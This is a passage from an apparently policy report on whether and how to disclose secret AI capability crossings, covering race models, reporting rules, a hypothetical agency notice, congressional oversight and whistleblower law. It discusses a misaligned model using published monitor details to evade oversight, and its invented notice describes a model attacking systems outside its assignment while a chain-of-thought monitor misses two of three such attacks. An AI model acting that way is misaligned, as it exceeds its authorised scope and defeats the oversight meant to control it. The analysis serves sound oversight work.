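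The rate seems fairly robust as a description of METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would mean that horizons grow by a factor of about 6.6 to 10 each year. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, which depends only on the ratios between horizons. But if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

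It is less clear that the rate describes useful work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and by early 2026 the strongest models could do almost all of them, as METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's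 chart predict.

No formula converts task length into a capability threshold, and a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. METR's trend in task length is probably a better guide to cyberattack, where success is easy to check, than to work that depends on judgement. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only public models and may omit some of those, so it cannot show how far ahead a hidden model is.

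### The case for secrecy

The most direct argument for secrecy is that publication spreads dangerous methods. A working exploit is useful to anyone who can run it, and a description of how to train a model to write exploits is useful to any developer with enough chips. Biologists already face this problem. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of gene sequences for Ebola and influenza, whose publication made governments worry more about who could use them. Even a bare announcement can help others develop a capability, because people who know that something is possible will put more effort into it.

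This argument is strong for technical details but much weaker for the fact that a threshold has been crossed. Since OpenAI has already announced what Astra can do, attackers would learn little from news that a second model could do the same. Disclosing the first crossing in a new field is harder to judge, since it could draw attackers to an area nobody had thought worth trying.

Secrecy can also protect a model from theft. Thieves can learn from an announcement which organisation has something worth stealing, and a full account of its safeguards would help them plan. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use published details of its monitors to evade them. But the people most likely to misuse secret information may also be the most likely to get it, because a foreign intelligence service can steal or buy secrets and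 a safety researcher at a university cannot. Soviet spies, for example, knew about the Allied atomic research years before the public did.

A rival state might also react violently to disclosure. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe research on why states hide weapons programmes. A state that expects a rival to gain a sudden advantage may attack first, and a state can often bargain better if others do not know its strength. One of the studies they review found that a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its mere existence. On that evidence, publishing a forecast that a project will cross a threshold next spring could be more dangerous than acknowledging the project.

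Rivals who know nothing may also overreact. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States put speed before safety in building the bomb partly because it was uncertain about German progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged the President to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Disclosure can therefore calm or provoke a rival, depending on whether the truth is less or more alarming than what the rival already believes.

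Companies also argue that publishing their research would help competitors build dangerous models sooner. Anthropic gave this reason when it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the report on Anthropic's rate of progress. The reason may be sincere, but the removal also protects Anthropic's business, and readers who cannot see the deleted passages cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

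### Does it help if rivals know?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument for secrecy. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

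A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is low, teams differ little in capability compared with what they can gain by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and each such win is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

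*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses *s* = its lead over the second team ÷ *e*, up to 1, so a leader with a close rival takes very little care. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams under these rules.

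| *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. This holds in every row when the starting point is complete ignorance. But a developer that tests its models already knows its own capability, so disclosing a crossing moves the race from the fourth column to the fifth. That raises the risk in two rows, lowers it in one and leaves it unchanged in one. Armstrong and colleagues note the exception that public information can be safer when enmity is low and safety cuts matter a lot. They also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

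The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and never react to what a rival does next. It also assumes that the highest score always wins, with no room for luck. It leaves out the main benefit of disclosure, which is that outside researchers could use the disclosed information to make anyone's AI safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model of two states, each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability:

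e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and more than 99% when *m* is 10. The original model is the extreme case in which any lead is enough to win. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. They expect races to be decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an old one, and successive AI models arguably fit that description.

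People who are far behind in a race may take more risks instead of relaxing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants play a race in which unsafe moves brought faster progress and more money, but also a higher chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Falling behind led participants to play less safely. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, so the result may not carry over to governments or companies. The result is still a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how far ahead a project is.

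Hidden progress also makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. "Pacing" means that both firms keep to the speed of safety research. If each sees the other's progress only after a delay *L*, a firm that secretly goes at full speed has built up a lead before anyone notices:

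lead = *L* × (1 − *g*)

If the delay is one year and safety research advances at half of full speed, the cheating firm would gain half a year's full-speed progress. If the delay is one month, it would gain about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however open they are. In a middle range of risk, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough, and when the risk is high enough, the firms can pace at any delay. Outside evaluators working inside each company would shorten the delay.

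Openness can backfire here too. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If a firm takes too long to detect that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. Fast enough detection solves this problem, but when the firms trust each other only moderately, a partial improvement can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

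These models differ on whether rivals should know each other's exact position, and the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as enmity and decisiveness. The models give no reason to hide how an AI system fails or which kinds of safeguard worked, since neither fact shows a rival how close the race is.

### What the ICML paper would have companies report

Charnock and colleagues' paper, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, covers models that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining its own systems, even if the public can use the same models. It divides what a company should report into four categories.

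| Category | Example of a question | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattack? | Outsiders see jumps in ability and the pace of progress | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | How long do models work without a person steering them? | Outsiders can judge how serious an accident might be | Competitors learn how the company works |
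| Safety mitigations | How has the company tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers can too |
| Governance | Which uses are prohibited, and who has access? | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages risk well | Weak practices damage its reputation |

They think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a company could tell auditors at once which public model an internal one derives from, and tell everyone else after a short delay. They would keep figures on computing power in private reports, because a sudden shift towards internal research might alarm competitors.

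If a company can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: what worrying behaviour it monitors for and how it will respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if there is a significant change. Fixed dates are easier to enforce. Reports after each significant change are more informative, but they rely on the company to notice the change and admit it.

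Some problems with disclosure are harder to fix. Pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining its own practices, because it would have to report what it found. A company could also use a competitor's weaker practices to excuse its own. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that could be used against them. Their argument is plausible only if someone may later see the evidence, which is much less likely when the model is classified.

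### Judging each fact separately

The four categories were designed for companies, and a classified crossing needs finer ones. An agency could hardly publish what it uses a cyberattack model for, but it might publish how the model failed in tests. To decide whether to disclose a fact, the agency can compare how it would help readers reduce the danger with what it would newly allow an attacker or rival to do.

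| Fact | Who needs it | Harm from publication | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crossing happened | Safety researchers, defenders, legislators | Rivals may speed up, and thieves learn of a target | Publish |
| Domain | Defenders in that field | Could draw attackers to a new field | Publish, after a delay if the field is new |
| Date | Forecasters, investigators | An exact day may help to identify the model | Publish the quarter |
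| Test method | Evaluators | Tasks may reveal unpatched flaws or what defenders can detect | Publish the design and withhold the tasks |
| Score | Forecasters, the developer's safety staff | Shows rivals the size of the lead | Publish a range |
| Safeguards | Researchers who test safeguards | Details show what to get around | Publish the types and give details to testers |
| Failures seen | Anyone who runs a similar model | May describe a way past a monitor | Publish kinds and rates |
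| Technical details | Owners of the flawed software | Direct use in attacks | Tell the owners and withhold from others |

These treatments are judgements, and a particular case could justify a different one. The presumption of publication should be strongest for failures, because safety researchers most lack information about them and the most common reason to hide them is embarrassment, which is not a valid ground for classification under US rules. Whether to publish the score is a closer call, because forecasters and rivals want it for much the same purpose.

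Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. If only three companies have a model good enough to adapt, then the domain, the quarter and a description of the tools may be enough to identify whose model an agency used. Whoever approves a notice has to check the whole text as well as each line.

### A notice for a hypothetical cyber-capable model

Suppose an intelligence agency has adapted a commercial model and found that it meets the second condition of OpenAI's Critical level. Every detail of the following notice is invented.

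> **Notice of a capability crossing, January to March 2028**
>
> An AI model that this agency operates can devise and carry out new cyberattack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Our testers first recorded this result during the quarter. The model is adapted from one that a company had already trained, and the company knows the result. We ran 40 tests of up to 72 hours each on copies of real networks with no outside connection. The model could run software and direct other agents, and staff contributed no ideas. It reached its goal in between a quarter and a half of the tests. In three tests, it attacked a system outside its assignment. A monitor that read its chain of thought missed two of these attacks, which staff later found in the network logs. We now use the model only on an isolated network, and staff check the logs after every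 session. We have withheld the model's name, the targets, the exact score and all attack methods. We have told the owners of the affected software about the flaws. We will publish the next notice by 30 June, whether or not there has been another crossing. A hash of the full classified report is attached.

Item 5 would probably be the most useful to safety researchers, who could run similar tests with public models to see whether network logs catch attacks that a chain-of-thought monitor misses. The total of 40 matters as much as the three failures because readers need both to calculate a rate. The three failures show that the monitor can miss attacks, but 40 tests are too few to estimate precisely how often it does. The observed rate is 7.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

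Item 3 helps evaluators judge whether the testers tried hard enough and run a comparable test elsewhere. Forecasters get a date and a rough success rate. Defenders learn that they should prepare for such attacks, but only those who own the affected software learn which weakness to repair.

An attacker would learn from the notice that such a model exists, but would not get a target, a flaw or a prompt. A foreign government would gain more, because it would learn that this agency has the capability and that one kind of monitor has failed to control it. The agency might reasonably delay item 5 until it had improved the monitor, but it would need a deadline, or the delay could become permanent.

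A reader could check very little of this. The agency might have invented the crossing to frighten an adversary, or run 60 tests and left out 20 that went badly. Its testers might have used a weaker standard for "hardened" than OpenAI's did. Outsiders couldn't confirm that the isolated network exists, or that the company's safety staff heard the result. If the agency later declassified the full report, readers could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it since the notice, but not whether it was true when written.

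The promise in item 8 makes silence slightly more informative, since outsiders would notice a missed date. But a June notice reporting no new crossing would depend on what the agency chose to test. Another agency that made no such promise could also have crossed the same threshold without publishing anything.

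## Oversight by people with security clearances, and whistleblowing

An agency's notice of a crossing is easier to trust if someone independent of it has read the classified report behind the notice. In the United States, some members of Congress and government inspectors can see classified projects. They may learn of a crossing because officials have to report to them, because they ask, or because an insider complains.

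### Reports on special access programs

The Department of Defense cannot start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies Congress's defence committees. Section 119 of the military code, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines these as the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber and the Appropriations subcommittees on defence. It also provides for an annual report with a brief description of each program, its major milestones, its past costs and its estimated costs for the next few years.

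The costs would help a committee notice a large training project, because a $5.7 billion cluster would stand out in a list of individual programs. Outsiders see only a total for all classified research. But the section doesn't require test results, so a program could report that it had finished training a model without mentioning that the model could break into hardened networks. An existing program that switches to a stronger model may not have to send a new notice, because the 30-day rule applies when a program begins.

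The annual reports may also have stopped. A note below the section lists them among the reports that Congress ended effective 31 December 2021. The committees probably still see much of the same information when they review the budget. The note does not affect the 30-day rule.

For a "waived" program, the Secretary of Defense can give some information only to the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee if he decides that including it in a report would harm national security. Even counting the subcommittees, at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress would receive it. Unlike the Secretary, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, can also waive the 30-day notice, as long as the chairmen and senior minority members are told about the program, under the law in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

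Members who learn of a crossing can question officials in closed session and press their committees to withhold money or attach conditions. In a waived program, they would have to persuade most of their colleagues without telling them the reason. Cleared committee staff can help with ordinary programs, but few are likely to have tested a frontier model.

### The intelligence committees

The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee agencies such as the CIA and the NSA. The National Security Act requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including significant failures. For covert action, the President can limit the first notice to eight congressional leaders.

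If an agency's model attacked a system outside its assignment, the agency would probably have to tell the committees. It is less clear whether an agency would have to report a test result, since the NSA could treat a chatbot's benchmark score as routine technical work. A bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has a section on reports about "novel uses" of AI. If those reports cover only uses, they could leave out a model that an agency had tested but not yet used.

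The 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee allows it to vote to release classified information. If the President objects, the full Senate decides. A single member of Congress can also read secrets aloud in Congress without risking prosecution, because the Constitution protects legislative speech. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. However, colleagues may punish a member who does this, and agencies may respond by sharing less.

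Congress has little technical expertise of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A new House caucus on AI safety plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those contacts may be knowledgeable, but a caucus can't give them access to a classified program.

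It has also become harder for Congress to get answers directly from AI companies. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that don't comply. An AI company with Pentagon contracts would therefore have to contact the White House before telling a committee about its classified work. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January 2027, but court disputes over privilege can take a long time.

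### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received his first briefing on an NSA program that intercepted Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. He had held the post since January, according to UPI (2005). On the day of the briefing, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney: "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (CBS News).

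Rockefeller explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that security restrictions prevented him from consulting staff or counsel on his own (letter text in Emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines*, 2010). He couldn't discuss the program with other senators on his committee either, according to Talking Points Memo. The journalist James Risen wrote, in a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, that there was no evidence Cheney ever replied. Rockefeller released the letter on 19 December 2005, 29 months after writing it and three days after The New York Times revealed the program.

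The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* reports that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had never heard an objection from Rockefeller and called the release of the letter "a bit disingenuous". Roberts also disputed that Rockefeller had been powerless, according to The Washington Times (2005). He had a point, because Rockefeller could have pressed for access for his staff or raised the matter with Roberts, who had also been briefed. But the letter is good evidence that Rockefeller did not understand the program well enough to judge it, and more determination alone would not have fixed that.

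A senator who heard about a hidden AI model could easily be in the same position. If officials said that the model met a threshold and that a monitor keeps it under control, the senator would need to ask how many tests they ran, whether the model could hide its errors from that monitor, and whether they tested the version in use. Someone who has never tested a model may not think of these questions. Letting the senator consult one independent expert could therefore be more useful than briefing several more senators.

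Oversight became easier once the program was public. In June 2006 Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote Cheney a letter about it "to establish a public record" (2006). Specter could argue the case to lawyers, engineers and voters, while Rockefeller had not been able to ask any of them for help.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an internal watchdog who reports to both the head of an agency and Congress. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA each have one, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a whole. Inspectors general can demand records, interview staff and hire experts, including for work on classified programs. Their own staff are mostly auditors, investigators and lawyers.

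Inspectors general can most easily catch a hidden crossing when an agency has broken a rule, for example by skipping a required test or ignoring a threshold. If no rule requires a test, they have less to check. They can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of the CIA can each stop an investigation to protect national security, but must then give Congress the reason.

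The President can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector who expects the same treatment may be slower to report an unwelcome finding.

Inspectors general can also inform the public. In July 2009, the inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified report on the surveillance program that had worried Rockefeller. The report criticized the legal theories behind the program (Leopold 2009). It came nearly eight years after the program began and more than three years after the press had revealed it. The report shows that inspectors general can explain a secret program once it is public, but it is weaker evidence that they would be the first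 to reveal one.

### The legal route for intelligence whistleblowers

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence staff and contractors a lawful way to take classified information to Congress:

1. The employee reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible, and sends it to the head of the agency.
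3. The head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

If everyone keeps to the deadlines, the committees hear of the concern within 21 days. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. A tester who reported that an agency was using a model known to evade its monitor would have a good case. But if the tester thought that outside safety researchers should know about a well-guarded model, they might be told that this was a policy disagreement.

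In 2019, an intelligence officer used this route to complain about a phone call between President Trump and the president of Ukraine, but the complaint reached the committees late. The inspector general found it credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it within seven days because Justice Department lawyers advised him that it was not an urgent concern. The committees received it about a month after he did. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide which complaints are urgent.

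The main advantage of this route for AI is that the whistleblower may be an expert. A committee could learn of a crossing from the person who ran the test and ask them what the result means. Later laws prohibit reprisals, but intelligence employees generally have to seek a remedy inside the executive branch rather than in court.

### Britain's system

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Prime Minister nominates its nine members from both Houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold some information, and the committee usually cannot examine an operation that is still under way. The Prime Minister can also remove sensitive material from the committee's public reports, but each report must state whether anything has been removed.

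A separate Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how the agencies use surveillance and hacking powers. The law requires the commissioner to have a panel of technology experts, the kind of help Rockefeller lacked. Staff can give the commissioner information for these reviews without breaching their duty of secrecy.

The panel's remit is investigatory powers, so it could plausibly look at a model that GCHQ used for hacking, but probably not at one in a defence research laboratory. An intelligence officer who went to a newspaper instead would have no public-interest defence under the Official Secrets Act.

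### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A bill in the US Senate would make large AI suppliers report more to the Pentagon. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 5601 on 29 September 2026. It covers companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it applies only if the company has also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or uses a model from a company that has.

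The main duties, as described by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, are:

- **Every 90 days:** certify that the information already given to the Pentagon is still accurate and complete.
- **Within 72 hours:** report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.
- **Within seven days:** report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour.

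Companies would also have to disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. The seven days start only when a company discovers that a problem is material, so it could spend a month deciding whether strange behaviour mattered and still meet the deadline.

These reports would go to the Pentagon, not the public. The Secretary of Defense would have seven days to tell the Armed Services committees about an acute security risk, so the committees might not hear about it until ten days after the company discovered it. The published accounts describe no similar duty to pass on reports of worrying behaviour.

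It is also unclear whether a company would have to report a crossing. The new bill grew out of S. 4656, which Gillibrand introduced in June and which lists "unexpected cyber offense capability" as reportable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That is close to a crossing, but a company that had predicted the result could argue that it was not unexpected. According to Defense One (2026), S. 4656 would also require 15 days' notice to the defence committees before the military used AI in certain high-consequence operations, or in some cases notice within 48 hours afterwards. Congress might then learn of a capability when the military was about to use it.

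The new bill is mainly about spies and sabotage. In a letter to the Pentagon, Banks called insider threats at AI companies "a direct risk to military operations", according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The bill's reporting duties might reveal a crossing by accident, but they would help less with a model that the Pentagon had trained further itself, because they fall on contractors.

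S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and seems to have gone no further by early December. A weaker House proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require only voluntary guidance for companies and an unclassified report to Congress by July 2028. Negotiators were still working on the annual defence bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so they could still add either version. If they don't, and neither chamber acts separately, S. 5601 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

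Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover threshold crossings more directly. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to attack critical infrastructure, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious cases. Like S. 5601, the bill would not clearly cover a model that an agency built for itself.

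### Safety researchers with clearances

Some outside safety researchers could get security clearances and examine classified models. The Federation of American Scientists' plan to use federally funded research centres as assessors is one version of this. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the NSA review powerful models before deployment. The government could solve part of that problem by granting clearances to outside testers, who could then check the NSA's work.

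#### Selection and independence

An agency that chooses its own reviewers can avoid people who are likely to object, but if outsiders choose them without vetting, the agency would reasonably fear spies. A scientific body such as the National Academies could nominate reviewers. Security officials could reject a nominee only on security grounds and would have to record why. Reviewers would also need to declare shares in AI companies, since many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for one.

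Two American bodies show how independent reviewers can lose their funding or their members. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government on classified technical questions since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract, and the group survived because another agency agreed to support it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members have clearances, concluded in 2014 that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving too few for a quorum. Fixed terms and funding from outside the agency under review would help protect reviewers of AI models, though neither would protect them completely.

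#### Access to the weights and tests

To check a model's test score, a reviewer needs the logs of every test, including the failures, and enough time to run new tests with the tools that the agency's staff use. With access to the weights, the reviewer could also train a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, test it for capabilities that the refusals had masked, and compare hashes to confirm that the agency uses the version it tested.

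The reviewer should work on the agency's own machines, because copying the weights elsewhere would create more chances to steal them. The agency would then control the reviewer's equipment and working hours, and could use that control to obstruct the review. A written minimum for access, such as four weeks with a stated number of chips, would make obstruction easier to prove.

#### The right to publish

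A reviewer could have the right to issue an unclassified summary on a fixed date, so that outside researchers learn something too. The agency would have perhaps 30 days to remove specific classified facts, and the reviewer would note any removals in the summary. The intelligence committees could settle disputes.

A bill on protecting AI systems from theft already uses part of this approach. It would require the NSA to send the intelligence committees two reports, each with an unclassified public version, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*. Those reports would cover security guidance, but the same rule could apply to reports on the abilities of secret models.

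#### Capture and silence

A clearance can also silence the person who gets it. Cleared staff sign secrecy agreements that last for life, and many must submit related writing for review before they publish it. A researcher who learns from a classified test that a common type of monitor fails may hesitate to write about the flaw for fear of revealing the classified result, even if the same flaw could be found with a public model. The field could lose some of its best critics this way. Clearing only a few people would limit the loss, as would a written promise not to restrict work based only on public sources.

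Capture is slower and harder to prove. Reviewers depend on the agency for interesting work, and after several years they may come to share its view of what is acceptable. Regular rotation would help. So would a duty to report, because a reviewer who is only permitted to speak can always find a reason to wait. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would impose such a duty on private verifiers of AI models. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, says they would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government. A similar rule could require cleared reviewers to report to the intelligence committees.

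### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous AI model can be legal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes his case and a complaint by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including him, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but no law forced it to.

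Several laws and bills now cover part of the problem.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants, but not those at intelligence agencies | Lawbreaking, waste, specific dangers to the public | In force |
| Defense contractor law | Employees of Pentagon contractors, except on intelligence work | Contract abuses, specific dangers to the public | In force |
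| California's SB 53 | AI company employees whose job is managing serious safety risks | Specific catastrophic dangers, violations of the act | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, lawbreaking, failure to respond to a specific danger | Pending |
| HALO Act | Personnel who report problems with military AI | Misuse, safety concerns, civil liberties violations | Pending |

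The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help most when a company had kept a crossing secret, because an employee could report a failure to deal with a danger even if the company had broken no other law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The HALO Act would add confidential and anonymous channels for reports about military AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

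None of these measures gives anyone a right to hand classified information to a journalist or an uncleared safety researcher. If an engineer finds in a company's own test that a model has crossed a threshold, SB 53 might protect a report to California's attorney general. If the engineer ran the same test under a classified contract, they could lawfully report the result only to officials with the right clearance, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. An engineer who told anyone else could face prosecution. They could also lose their clearance, and with it their job, whatever the employer thought of the disclosure.

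A draft plan for reporting AI incidents to the Defense Department would accept classified information through a protected channel. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, it promises only that a person who reports in good faith will not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". An official could therefore still punish a contractor by citing one other reason. The draft wording also concerns contracts, so it would not protect an employee whose company dismissed them.

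### A checklist for an oversight arrangement

The first two questions matter most, because the later safeguards cannot work unless someone tests the model and someone is required to report the result.

| Question | A crossing is likelier to surface if | It is likelier to stay hidden if |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to test the model? | A rule names the tester, the threshold and the date | Testing is optional |
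| What triggers a report? | Reaching the threshold is enough | Only an accident, a theft or a new use counts |
| When does the deadline start? | On the day of the test result | When the project decides that the result matters |
| Who hears? | People outside the project's chain of command | Only the officials who run or fund it |
| Can they get technical help? | They can consult a cleared expert of their own choice | They have to rely on the project's briefers |
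| What can the expert examine? | The model in use and the logs of every test | A summary with a score |
| Can insiders reach the overseer? | They can do so without a manager's permission, and a court can protect them | The agency controls both the channel and the remedy |
| What can the overseer do? | Stop the money or the use of the model | Write a letter |
| Who can remove the overseer? | Removal requires a stated cause and outside approval | The people under review can do it at will |
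| What does the public get? | An unclassified summary on a fixed date, with any deletions marked | Whatever the agency chooses to release |

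## Verification between governments

Oversight inside one country does little to reassure another. If a cleared reviewer found that the NSA had no model above a threshold, officials in Beijing would have no reason to believe it, and officials in Washington would be just as doubtful of a Chinese reviewer. Each government would want to inspect the other's projects itself but would fear that the other's inspectors had come to steal its secrets.

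*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets two standards for such checks: they should be very likely to detect a violation, and they should detect it before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The paper describes ten methods and sorts them by how much cooperation each needs. A state can use five without the other's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three more require inspectors to enter data centres, chip factories or AI developers' offices. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, depend on rules for how manufacturers build them.

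Of the five methods that need no permission, only whistleblowers are likely to reveal what a building's chips are computing. Other ways of finding out usually require access or special hardware, so most of the difficulty is in designing checks that a suspicious host would accept.

### The six layers

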